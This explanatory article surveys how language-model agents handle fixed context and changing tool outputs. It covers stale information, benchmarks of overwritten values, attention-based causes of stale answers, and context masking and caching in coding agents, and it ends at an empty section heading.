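# How language-model agents handle fixed and changing information when live outputs require them to revise their actions

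## What is fixed and what changes in an agent's context

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It reads text, issues a command, receives the command's output as more text, and continues. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". People use agents to write and repair software, and researchers have tried them on running networks and cloud services.

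Some of the text an agent reads stays the same throughout a task, such as the user's request and the tool descriptions. Other text arrives during the task and describes things that change, such as the status of a server. The agent knows about the server only through text produced at different moments, and some of that text may no longer be true.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so it relies on surrounding software, called the harness, to open files and run programs. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first combines the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request into one text and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured command such as "list the files in this folder". If the reply is a tool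 call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the text, and sends the whole text back. This repeats until the model replies with a message for the user. A single request can take hundreds of rounds.

A model's context is all the text it can read when it produces its next output. The model retains nothing between rounds, as Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so the harness resends everything each time and adds new material at the end. Leaving the earlier text unchanged saves money, because the provider can reuse its earlier computation, and charge less, only for the part of a request that exactly repeats the opening of the previous one. If an old line changes, the provider must recompute everything after it.

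The fixed part of the context can be very large. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated office, shopping and finance software and loaded the descriptions of more than 300 tools at the start. That opening text averaged about 30,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), compared with 1,750 for tool feedback. In a task with 11 rounds of tool calls, the model received the same opening 12 times, or about 360,000 tokens. Most harnesses would not load so many tools at once, but the example shows that tool feedback can be a small part of what an agent reads.

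The pattern goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). *ReAct* prompted Google's PaLM-540B with a few worked examples of thoughts, actions and observations in sequence, and the model continued in the same format. A thought is text the model writes for its own later use. It adds to the context but doesn't affect the outside world, so no observation comes back. On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the method beat agents trained by imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points. Gains elsewhere were smaller, and on one set of trivia questions the model did slightly better when it reasoned without looking anything up (29.4% against 27.4%).

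*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for these gains. Based on its experiments, the paper attributes the performance to the close similarity between the worked examples and the test tasks, not to the mixing of thoughts with actions. This criticism concerns why a certain prompt worked in 2022, not the loop, which nearly everyone kept. In *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling*, Jia, Kawaharazuka and Okada (2026) programmed ReAct and a supposedly quite different agent side by side and found that their code differed only marginally.

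### Static context, live output and stale information

Static context is the instructions, tool descriptions and stated facts about the setting that the agent assumes will hold for the whole task. Live output is text that the environment returns during the task, such as a command result, a server response, an error message or a measurement. The current state is what is true of the environment now, whether or not the context records it. Stale information is a statement in the context that was once true of the environment but no longer is.

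Context that is assumed to be static can still change. A message near the start of a Codex conversation gives the agent's working folder. If that folder changes midway, Bolin explains, the harness usually adds a second message in the same format and leaves the first in place. The context then contains two working folders, and the model has to use the later one. External tool servers can also change their list of tools during a conversation.

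According to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, Claude Code's harness loads the state of the project's version history, including recent commits (saved changes), at the end of the system prompt (the standing instructions). The agent's own first commit can make that snapshot out of date. The harness also reads the project's main instruction file at the start of a session and keeps that copy, so the model does not see later edits until the harness loads the file again. Anthropic's *Give Claude context* advises users to delete old entries from this file because "outdated instructions are worse than none".

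Live output, by contrast, is current when it arrives but can become outdated while it remains in the context. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) describes tool outputs as snapshots. It defines an output from an earlier step as stale if it is still in the context and reading the same source again would return something different. In the paper's example, an online shop offers free shipping above a certain order value. An agent reads the configuration file and finds a threshold of 100. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When asked whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent wrongly answers no.

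The line with the 100 in it did not change when it became false, and it kept the same format and position in the log. Some harnesses help the agent notice such changes. For example, Claude Code adds a note when a file the agent has read changes on disk, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The old copy still remains in the conversation.

Age alone also does not show whether an output is still correct. A server's address from the first step may still be right two hundred steps later, while a status line can be wrong after a second. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) acknowledges that true staleness cannot be observed directly and uses age as a proxy, counting an output as "stale" once it falls outside a window of recent turns. Harnesses that clear or summarise old outputs often use the same proxy.

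### Partial observation

The theory for this situation is much older than language models. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) starts with a robot finding its way around an office building. The robot has a map but cannot see where on the map it is. Its sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner, and its wheels sometimes carry it too far. The robot's true location is a hidden state. Each observation depends on that state but doesn't fully reveal it, so the robot chooses its actions using its history. If it used only its latest observation, it would do the same thing in every place that looked alike.

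Yao and colleagues describe a language-model agent in the same terms. The context at step *t* is the list (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ), where each *o* is an observation and each *a* is an action. The model has to produce the next action, *a*ₜ, from this list.

The two agents carry forward different things, though. Kaelbling and colleagues' robot keeps an estimate of where it is and replaces that estimate after every move. In their small example, there are four squares in a row, the goal is the third, and a move goes the wrong way one time in ten. The robot begins with equal odds of being on any of the other three squares. It moves east, does not see the goal, and now gives 10% to the first square and 45% each to the second and fourth. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, it gives the fourth square 74%. If the robot does this arithmetic correctly, it can discard its history,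 because the estimate already contains everything useful from that history.

The basic agent loop has no component that tracks the current state. The harness stores the raw history, and the model has to infer the current state from that log each time. The model can record its estimate as a thought, but that thought can also become outdated. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their repair system, which corrects outdated file contents in the context, does not revise summaries or plans that the agent has already derived from them.

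The agent causes some changes in the hidden state itself, for example by restarting a program or editing a file that earlier lines in its context describe. Its command then remains in the context as a hint that those lines may be out of date. Other changes come from a colleague, another agent or a failing disk, and these leave no trace in the context until a later output reveals them. Some environments also change while the model is still reasoning. An action can give the agent information as well as change the state. For example, Kaelbling and colleagues' robot may learn that it is in a dead end by crashing into the wall.

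### A web service that stops twice

In an invented example, a user tells an agent that a small website is down and asks it to restore the site. The static context contains the request, a tool for running commands, and the port (the numbered channel) on which the web service accepts connections.

| Step | The agent's command | Live output | The service at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restart the service | Done | Running |
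| 2 | Ask for its status | Active (running) | Running |
| – | None: the disk fills up and the service stops | None | Stopped |
| 3 | Request the home page | Connection refused | Stopped |
| 4 | Read the service's error log | No space left on device | Stopped |
| 5 | Delete old temporary files and restart | Done | Running |
| 6 | Request the home page | 200 OK (the page loaded) | Running |

After step 3, the context contains both "active (running)" and "connection refused". Each was correct when it arrived. If the agent treats the status line as current, it will conclude that the service is fine and look for the fault elsewhere, perhaps in the firewall. If it only restarts the service, it will read another "Done", and the service will stop again because the disk is still full.

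The refused connection is also ambiguous. The service could have stopped, or a colleague could have moved it to another port. If it was moved, the service would still be running and the stale line would be the port number in the static context, but the live output at step 3 would be the same. A second status check distinguishes the two cases, since it returns "stopped" in the first and "running" in the second.

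### Four tasks for the agent

To restore the site permanently, the agent has to notice that something has changed (step 3), identify the cause (step 4), revise its action to fit that cause (step 5) and verify the result (step 6). An agent can succeed at any one of these steps and fail at the next, so they are useful for comparing agents in very different settings.

Liu and colleagues built a test in which an agent could detect a change to its documents only by looking at them again. They turned 40 trivia questions into folders of documents and planted false sentences in them. As soon as an agent had read a false sentence, the test software restored the true one, and the agent's final answer had to match the restored documents. Claude Sonnet 5 got 20 of the 40 questions right, GLM 5.2 got 15 and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 24. With unaltered documents, all three got all 40 right.

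A one-line alert that a file had changed raised the scores only to 26, 23 and 31. In the detailed records for GLM 5.2, the model was right 17 times out of 18 when it reread the file after the alert, but 6 times out of 22 when it did not. The sample is small, the set-up is artificial, and the model may have been more likely to reread on easier questions. Still, the results suggest that a warning does little good unless the agent goes back to the source.

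The cause of a failure is hard to identify because error messages usually describe a symptom. *STT-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which conditions change during the task, found that models often notice a failure but misidentify its cause. In one run, the agent mistook a regulatory restriction for a technical fault and followed the wrong recovery path.

Agents that fail to revise their actions often repeat them. Yao and colleagues observed in 2022 that their model sometimes repeated its previous thoughts and actions and never got out of the loop. The agents in *STT-Arena* kept calling the same tools with similar inputs after the situation had changed, and one went on retrying a blocked route. Agents can fail to revise even when the new information is in their context. In one case from *STALE* (2026), which tests whether agents recognize when their memories are out of date, a memory system retrieved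 evidence of a user's new surroundings, but the resulting plan was not based on it.

Verification is the easiest of the four to skip, because the agent has usually just read output that suggests success. *Testing and Understanding Erroneous Planning in LLM Agents through Synthesized User Inputs* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which a user asks an agent to check the network speed and fix the problem if the speed is zero. The agent measures 0 Mbps, traces the fault to the server that assigns network addresses, restarts it, reads "Done" and finishes without measuring the speed again. The paper presents this as typical agent behavior, not as a mistake. The network may well have recovered, but "Done" confirms only that the restart command ran.

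Li and colleagues count skipped checks of this kind among the main reasons for failure in their simulated software, where the best model completed 55% of the tasks and people completed 94%. An agent that skips a check can miss more than confirmation of its last action. In the web-service example, the agent found out that the disk had filled up only because it requested the page at step 3 to check the first restart.

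## Values overwritten many times in one log

In the web-service example, the agent needed a new request to discover that a status line in its log was out of date. Many logs are easier to handle because they already contain the correction. When a variable changes, its new value appears below the old one, and the model only has to give the latest value. Guo, Fang and colleagues (*When Context Changes*, 2026) tested this case and found that models often give an old value anyway.

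The benchmark is called Controlled In-Context Memory (CICM). In CICM, a binding pairs a variable with a value, and a *stale binding* is an answer that gives an old value of the right variable. If a user changes a meal preference from gluten-free to Mediterranean, the answer "gluten-free" is a stale binding. Answering with a music genre would be a different mistake, because the genre belongs to another variable. The models read one finished text and answer one question, without tools or an agent loop. CICM therefore tests whether a model can work out which line in its context still holds, but not whether it can notice a change or verify a result.

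### Separating updates from length

Each update adds a line, so a log with many updates is also a long log, and models tend to do worse on long texts. Guo and colleagues varied the two separately. In their simplest task, a prompt assigns a series of numbers to one variable, and unrelated lines fill the prompt up to 20, 40 or 80 lines. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, was nearly perfect when the variable received only one value. Its accuracy fell once there were old values to confuse with the current one:

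| Old values in the prompt | 20 lines | 40 lines | 80 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 85% | 70% |
| 8 | 51% | 45% | 38% |

Length makes the problem worse but does little harm by itself. With two, four or eight old values in the prompt, the model gave 333 wrong answers. Of these, 331 were old values of the right variable, and the other two were values from elsewhere in the prompt.

Larger models can handle more updates. Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o still made some errors with 64 old values in 320 lines, but made none on prompts of the same length without overwrites.

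A harder test used conversations of 384 exchanges in which one record received 256 old identifiers before its current one. In one control, the earlier updates went to a different record, so the text was about as long and just as repetitive, but the record in question had no old identifiers. GPT-4o, which was allowed one sentence of reasoning, answered all 36 controls correctly but only 4 of the 36 overwrite prompts, giving old identifiers for the other 32. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reasoned at greater length, got all 36 overwrite prompts right, and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 34. Plain overwriting is therefore mostly a problem for older models and for models that answer with little reasoning.

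Multiple-choice questions can also hide this error. On a separate set of preference questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 70% whether it wrote its own answer or chose from a list. Old preferences made up 82% of its wrong answers when it wrote its own and 29% when it chose from a list. A benchmark that reports only accuracy would not show this difference.

### Which old value comes back

When Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value, it usually gave a recent one. With four old values in the prompt, 81% of these answers were the most recent of the four, compared with 25% for a random pick. With eight, the figure was 44%, compared with 12.5% for a random pick. GPT-4o made seven errors with 64 old values in the prompt, and in all seven it gave one of the last two old values.

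In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) saw a similar pattern in an earlier test with repeated updates. Wrong answers at first tended to be values from just before the final one. As updates accumulated, wrong answers also came from further back, and at very high loads some models gave values that had never appeared.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, found a different pattern. They gave 39 models interleaved updates to 46 categories and asked for either the first or the latest value of each. Every model did better on the first. With 300 values per category, average accuracy was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. When models got the latest value wrong, they tended to give an early one, even with only three values per category. Guo and colleagues point out that the two studies used different protocols, but they did not test which difference matters,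 so the direction of the bias remains unsettled. In both studies, the wrong answers were mostly real earlier values, and models very rarely invented one.

Mentioning an old value again near the question makes a model more likely to answer with it. CICM's first version of this test exaggerated the effect. Late in each of 600 dialogues, the user remarked that they were still thinking about the old choice, and Qwen2.5-7B then gave the old value 85% of the time. A reader could fairly take that remark as a change of mind. When Guo and colleagues reworded the remark to say that the old choice no longer applied, the rate fell to 25.5%.

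They then ran a cleaner test that changed only the position of the message calling the old value obsolete. Each pair of dialogues contained the same messages, but this one came 20 to 32 messages before the question in one version and 2 to 8 before it in the other. Moving it closer raised the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that gave the old value from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o never gave the old value in either version. On a more varied set of dialogues, the increase for Qwen2.5-7B was only about six percentage points, and Llama-3.1-8B showed no increase.

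Extra instructions did not reliably help. In the dialogues with the ambiguous remark, Guo and colleagues reworded the question to state that later mentions of earlier choices were not updates. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 80% to 89%, but Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 12% to 7%. They suggest that the phrase "earlier choices" may have made the smaller model more likely to give the old values, though the rewording changed other things too.

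### Logs in which each operation depends on earlier ones

Frontier models that can handle hundreds of plain overwrites still failed on a log that tracks 16 numbered slots, each holding a parcel or a software build. A "handoff" moves the contents of two, three or four slots around in a cycle. Only committed handoffs in production count, but the log also includes aborted handoffs and handoffs in a test environment. After 2,048 operations, the model must say what one slot now holds. The prompt contains the starting contents, the rules and every operation.

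GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 such questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 of 40, and nine of its runs reached the 128,000-token output limit without an answer. When Guo and colleagues gave the models the final contents of the slots instead of the history, both answered all 40 correctly. The models could therefore read the final contents but often failed to derive them from the history. The second prompt was also much shorter, so this comparison isolates the effect of the updates less cleanly than the controls for Qwen2.5-7B did.

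All 13 of Opus 4.8's wrong answers named an earlier occupant of the slot, but this is weak evidence of stale binding. Hundreds of handoffs move only 16 items, so nearly every item will have passed through nearly every slot, and almost any wrong answer would name an earlier occupant. In one written trace, Opus 4.8 followed the item backwards correctly through 210 moves, then picked the wrong slot at operation 514 and never recovered, which suggests a more ordinary tracking error.

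Sorting relevant operations from irrelevant ones also seems to be part of the difficulty. On four trial logs, GPT-5.6 Sol got none right with the full history, but all four right after Guo and colleagues removed the operations that didn't affect the answer. It also got all four right when they inserted an accurate list of the slot contents before the last 512 operations. They began a larger version of the first comparison but ran out of service credit, so these results rest on very few cases.

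*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) helps explain why the handoff logs are so much harder than plain overwrites. It sorts updates by how much they depend on what came before:

| Kind of update | Example |
|---|---|
| A value written once | x = 4 |
| A value overwritten by a new one | x = 4, later x = 2 |
| A value changed relative to itself | x = x + 3 |
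| Values exchanged between variables | x and y swap |

For an overwrite, the model needs only the last line that mentions the variable. For a swap, the answer depends on what the other variable held at that moment, which depends on earlier swaps, back to the start. The Gemini, Claude and GPT models in the study handled the first two kinds well. On the other two, their performance dropped sharply as the sequences grew longer, and was almost zero on the hardest problems.

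In another CICM test, some handoffs were marked "pending" and took effect only if a later line confirmed them. In one log, a handoff on line 876 took effect on line 1,007 and moved a new parcel into slot 14. Opus 4.8 named a parcel that had left that slot on line 848. It got 12 of 17 such logs right, compared with 16 of 17 when the same operations appeared on the lines where they took effect. It got five logs wrong only in the deferred form and one only in the direct form, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.22). Real logs often have this structure, for example when a job starts on one line and succeeds or fails much later.

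Some newer models do well on a smaller version of the swap problem. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) gave models five documents in which five people swap rooms 1,000 times and asked for everyone's final room. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each got all five documents right by reasoning alone, and GPT-6.2 Sol got four. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna and two large open models got none right. Lee's documents have fewer items, fewer events and no aborted operations than CICM's logs, so these results do not show how the newer models would do on those logs.

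### Reading the current value from inside the model

A wrong answer could mean that the model has lost track of the current value, or that it still has the information but doesn't use it. To tell these apart, Guo and colleagues studied smaller models whose internal numbers they could inspect.

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which it revises layer by layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden states. Researchers collect hidden states from many dialogues, label each with the correct current value, and fit a weighted sum of the numbers for every possible value. If the probe then predicts the right value on dialogues it has not seen, the hidden state must contain information about that value.

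CICM's main set has 1,200 dialogues with 21 possible values. Guo and colleagues trained a probe on the last layer's hidden state at the position where the model starts its answer, and tested it only on dialogues outside its training set. When Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value, the probe still gave the current value an average probability of 84.8%, which left at most about 15% for the old value. The average for Llama-3.1-8B was 82.2%. When they shuffled the labels before training, these averages fell to between 3% and 6%.

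After an adjustment for length, the probe's scores were about seven points lower on these errors than on correct answers, so the information is somewhat weaker. A probe also learns its own way of reading the hidden state, which may differ from the model's. The result shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it to answer.

### How much attention goes to old values

Models use attention to draw on earlier text. Each layer contains many attention heads. When a head processes the current position, it scores every earlier position by comparing that position's *key* with the current position's *query*. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head combines content from the earlier positions in those proportions.

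Guo and colleagues added up the weights that fall on the old assignments and those that fall on the current assignment, and defined the old-value share as

ρ_old = A_old / (A_old + A_current)

If the old assignments receive 0.3 of a head's attention and the current one receives 0.1, the old assignments' share of that combined attention is 75%. In Qwen2.5-7B, this share averaged 19.4 percentage points higher when the model gave an old value than when it answered correctly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was 1.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

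They call the tilt towards old values *attention drift*. It also appeared in a second comparison, between dialogues with a conflicting update and dialogues of the same length without one. All five models with reliable controls shifted attention towards the old value after the update, even when they answered correctly. However, this measure clearly distinguished right answers from wrong ones only in Qwen2.5-7B.

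To test whether attention causes the errors, they replaced parts of the computation. They took 120 prompts on which Qwen2.5-7B had failed and gave the variable in the earlier assignments a different name of the same length. All the values stayed where they were, but they no longer belonged to the variable in the question, and the model now answered correctly. The researchers saved the internal numbers from the successful run, copied one part at a time into the failed run, and measured how far the answer moved:

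R = 100 × (g_replaced − g_failed) / (g_successful − g_failed)

Here *g* is the model's score for the current value minus its score for the old one. An R of 100 means the replacement restored the full gap, and a negative R means it pushed the model further towards the old value.

| Part copied from the successful run | Average R |
|---|---|
| Hidden states, early and middle layers | −0.5 |
| Hidden states, late layers | 78.1 |
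| Keys of the old assignments | 49.2 |
| Key of the current assignment | −21.3 |

The late hidden states were bound to matter because they come just before the output, so the result for the keys is more informative. Changing the keys used to match the old assignments closed about half the gap, while changing the current assignment's key made things worse. This suggests that the old assignments are the source of the problem.

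Pythia-160M, a research model with 144 attention heads, was small enough for a more exhaustive search. Removing the heads that promoted old values corrected 38% of the errors in a held-out set. Removing random sets of heads corrected 9% on average, although some sets corrected almost 30%.

In another test on Pythia-160M, the researchers repaired the key of the updated line. This fixed 93% of failures when the question came straight after the update, but only 9% when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came in between. Later text can stop a model from using an update it registered correctly.

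### A worked example of the competition

Guo and colleagues explain the errors with a model of a single attention layer, in which the chance of giving a value equals its share of the attention. If the current value's score exceeds that of *k* equally scored old values by Δ, then the current value's share is

e^Δ / (e^Δ + k)

If there are four old values and all five scores are equal, then Δ is 0, e^Δ is 1, and the current value gets 1/5, or 20%. If its score rises by ln 4 (about 1.39), e^Δ becomes 4 and its share becomes 4/8, or 50%, while each old value gets 12.5%. With 64 old values, the same advantage gives the current value only 4/68, or about 6%, because the total is split among more values.

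This arithmetic alone cannot explain the recorded errors. In most of the experiments, the model always produced its most probable answer, and a current value with 50% still ranks above four old values with 12.5% each. It would also rank above 64 old values, because each would have less than 2%. The model gives a wrong answer only if an old value scores higher than the current one or the later layers turn a diluted signal into a mistake.

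Position alone does not guarantee that the latest value in a log will score highest. Many models encode position by rotating queries and keys through angles that depend on where they are in the text, so the match between them rises and falls with distance, like a sum of waves. The paper's example uses one wave that repeats every 10 positions. When the current value is 1 position before the question and the old value is 5 positions before it, the odds are about 6 to 1 in favor of the current value. If both values are moved five positions further back, the odds become about 6 to 1 in favor of the old value, although their order is the same. Real models combine many waves and can learn to track order in other ways, so the example shows only that this mechanism does not guarantee a preference for the latest value.

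Measurements from one attention head in Pythia-160M fit this account. When the model gave an old value, the current assignment scored on average 0.26 lower than the highest-scoring old one. In these cases, the current assignment received 40% of the head's attention to the assignment lines, and the old ones together received 60%.

### Redirecting attention

If misplaced attention causes the errors, shifting it to the current value should correct them. Guo and colleagues wrote a program that finds the current and old values in a dialogue. Just before the model answers, they add an amount β to the attention scores of the current value and subtract β from the scores of the old ones, in selected heads. This multiplies the ratio of current to old attention by e^(2β). In the example with four old values and equal scores, a β of ln 2 (about 0.69) would raise the current value's share of attention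 from 20% to 50%.

They compared this with a plain reminder, which states the current value in the conversation just before the question. β adapted to each prompt in the first five models below and was fixed in the last two.

| Model | Original accuracy | Attention redirected | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16% | 95% | 99% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28% | 93% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 89% | 65% |
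| Mistral-7B | 5% | 81% | 98% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47% | 92% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (fixed β) | 38% | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (fixed β) | 41% | 42% | 99% |

The adaptive version kept at least 98% of previously correct answers correct. Redirecting attention to random positions brought almost no gain, and reversing the direction lowered accuracy. These controls suggest that attention contributes to the errors rather than merely accompanying them.

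The method has serious limits as a practical repair. The program must already have the current value, so it could answer the question itself. The method relies on fixed sentence patterns, and the test dialogues used the same patterns and vocabulary as the calibration dialogues. It also needs access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models do not have. Guo and colleagues tested it only on direct questions about a value, not on an agent's choice of action. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it did no better than using random heads. A reminder needs no access to the internals and worked better in four of the seven models.

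### Gathering the relevant operations at the question

A person following a log might keep a mental picture of the situation and update it at every line, as Kaelbling and colleagues' robot does with its location. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines whether language models do this. Its test texts describe objects in seven boxes, then describe objects being added, removed or moved, and end with a sentence for the model to complete, such as "Box 1 contains the".

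If the model kept a running record of every object's location, its hidden state at the end of the text should contain that record. Tang and colleagues trained one group of probes to find each object's location and another to detect only whether an object is in the box that the question asks about. For the objects mentioned in the text, CodeLlama-13B's location probes stayed below 30% accuracy (guessing would give about 12%), while the probes for the box in question reached nearly 90% (guessing would give about 50%). The model collected the relevant information all at once when the question identified the box, and did not seem to work through the operations one by one in successive layers. A linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, so the model could still have kept a running record.

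This shortcut leads to specific errors. CodeLlama-13B marks an object as removed without linking the removal to a particular box. Tang and colleagues therefore predicted that an instruction to remove a hat from Box 0 would also make the model omit a hat in Box 3. CodeLlama-13B made this error 84% of the time, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B made it 49% of the time. When the text removed an object and later put it into another box, CodeLlama-13B left the object out in 62% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in only 1%.

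Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, reached a similar conclusion about swaps. In their texts, two boxes exchange their contents once. Oh and Demberg copied the model's internal numbers from its run on one version of the text into its run on another, either just after the swap or just before the answer. Copying just before the answer had the stronger effect, which suggests that the model keeps the original contents and applies the swap when it answers. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer correctly 89% of the time, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size.

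These findings fit well with CICM's. In all three studies, the old statements remain available inside the model, and much of the choice between them happens late, near the answer. But part of the damage can happen earlier. In 39 of 121 failures, Pythia-160M already favored the old value right after the update. The faults also differ between studies. Guo and colleagues describe attention going to the wrong assignment, while Tang and colleagues describe a removal mark that applies too widely.

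Almost all of this evidence comes from small models:

| Finding | Models tested |
|---|---|
| A probe can read the current value during errors | Pythia-160M, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Old-value share clearly higher during errors | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Replacing components changes the answer | Pythia-160M, Qwen2.5-7B |
| Adaptive redirection corrects most old-value errors | Five models of 3 to 9 billion parameters |
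| Models apply a swap when they answer | Four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters |
| Models gather operations at the question | CodeLlama-13B, Llama-3.1-70B |

None of these studies examined the internal workings of GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 4.8. Both models also write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, so attention drift may explain little of their failures on the long logs.

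### Reasoning before each action

Writing out its reasoning can help a model work out the state step by step, as it already did with older models. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) gave models up to ten updates. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell to about chance after two or three, while Llama 3 70B stayed mostly accurate if it wrote out its reasoning.

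Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested an agent that had to move unlocked files into an archive and leave locked ones alone. From time to time, a message announced that a background job had switched a file's lock but did not give the new setting, so the agent had to work it out from the last known one. When Qwen3-8B gave commands without reasoning, 23% of its attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. When it reasoned before each command, about 2% did.

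Qwen3-8B made more errors when it relied on old reasoning instead of reasoning afresh. In each test case, an earlier note had correctly said that a file was unlocked, and the agent was then told that a switch had locked it. Without fresh reasoning, the agent still moved the file in 31 of 75 cases when it could see its earlier notes and in 10 of 75 when it could not, so the outdated notes made its behavior worse. Fresh reasoning reduced the 31 errors to 21. In all 21, the same file had switched before, and the model apparently confused the new announcement with an earlier one. In a repeat of the test, numbering the announcements reduced these errors from 26 to 13.

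Models given the current state also did not always act on it. In another test, Mouseli and Moayedi placed an accurate table of every file's lock directly before the command. Without its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B still broke the rule in 32% of its attempts, compared with 49% without the table and 6% with its own reasoning. In CICM's long logs, a correct summary was enough, but the models only had to read out a value. These agent results come from models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, and larger models may make better use of such a table.

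Another option is to keep the state outside the model. Lee asked models to list the swaps in each stretch of a document, and an ordinary program then applied them in order. With this method, eight models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, got all five of the 1,000-swap documents right, while two small models, each with 4 billion parameters, got three. Claude Sonnet 5.5 could already solve these documents by reasoning, but its median time fell from 136 seconds to 10, with the stretches processed in parallel. The format of these documents was so regular that a simple text-matching program could read them without a language model. On comments from real software projects, where people describe changes in their own words, a small model Lee trained for the job identified the recorded value only 69% of the time, compared with 61% for a baseline that relied on how often each value occurred.

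## Managing old and new tool outputs in a coding agent's context

The logs in the overwriting experiments had one short line per update. A coding agent's log contains whole files, search results and test reports, and on a long task it can outgrow the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can read at once. The harness then has to remove some of the log and may remove a fact the agent still needs, but keeping everything would leave outdated copies of files alongside current ones.

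*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes how OpenDev manages old and new tool outputs. OpenDev is an open-source coding agent that works in the terminal, the text window where developers type commands. The engineering report explains design decisions and the failures that led to them, but contains few measurements.

### A long session in OpenDev

OpenDev assembles its standing instructions from separate files and includes only those that apply. For example, it loads the rules for git only in projects that use git. Fixed material, such as the agent's role, safety rules and tool guidance, comes first, followed by details of the current session. The user's request, the agent's tool calls and their outputs come after that, in the order they occur.

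Tool outputs fill 70–80% of the context in a typical session. OpenDev shortens some of them on arrival. If an output exceeds 8,000 characters, the harness saves it to a file and gives the model a 500-character preview and the file's location. Bui reports that shortening outputs let sessions run for 30–40 turns, up from 15–20, before the harness had to summarise anything.

As the context fills up, the harness removes more:

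| Share of the window in use | What OpenDev does |
|---|---|
| 70% | Logs a warning |
| 80% | Replaces older outputs with short pointers to saved copies |
| 85% | Deletes outputs well outside the recent ones and marks the gap |
| 90% | Keeps only the most recent outputs |
| 99% | Has a model summarise the middle of the conversation and keeps recent messages word for word |

Masking replaces an old output with a placeholder, and compaction replaces the history with a summary. Before compaction, OpenDev saves the whole conversation to a file. The summary gives that file's location and lists the files the agent has read or changed. According to Bui, the staged approach reduced the peak space that outputs took up by about 54%.

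These stages depend on an output's age and the available space, not on whether it is still true. To catch outdated files, OpenDev separately records when the agent read each file and compares that time with the file's last modification before an edit. If the file has changed since, OpenDev rejects the edit and tells the agent to read the file again. In the trivia test by Liu, Fang and Qian, a one-line alert helped little unless the agent reread the source, and OpenDev makes rereading compulsory. But the check covers only edits, so an agent that answers a question from an old copy of a file gets no error.

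### Why unchanged text is cheaper

Prompt caching reuses earlier computation for the unchanged opening of a request. It stops at the first token that differs, because the keys and other internal numbers that a model computes for each token depend on all the tokens before it. A clock at the top of the instructions would invalidate the whole cache whenever it changed, but moving it to the very end would preserve almost all of the cache. This is why OpenDev puts its fixed instructions first. They make up 80–90% of the standing instructions, and Bui estimates that caching cuts the cost of resending them by about 88%.

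Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, express the cost of a run in units of one uncached input token:

cost = U + cC + pO

Here U, C and O are the numbers of uncached input, cached input and output tokens, and *c* and *p* are the relative prices of cached and output tokens. In the Anthropic and OpenAI price lists they consulted, a cached token costs 2.5–10% as much as an uncached one. They also cite a study of 8,058 Claude Code and Codex sessions in which 95.6% of input tokens came from the cache.

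Deleting an old output makes every later request shorter, but the provider has to process the text after it again at full price. If the harness deletes B tokens, S tokens follow them and R requests remain, the deletion saves money when

R × c × B > (1 − c) × S

Suppose the harness deletes an output of 1,000 tokens with 5,000 tokens after it, and a cached token costs a tenth of the full price. Each later request then saves the full price of 100 tokens. Reprocessing the 5,000 tokens costs an extra 4,500 at full price, so the deletion saves money only if the agent makes more than 45 further requests. Without a cache discount, reprocessing adds no extra cost, so any deletion saves money. With a discount, it is best to delete large outputs early, and to delete several at once so that the tokens after them are reprocessed only once.

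Caching therefore works best when the history only grows, but older and smaller models confused old values with current ones in logs of this kind.

### Masking compared with summaries

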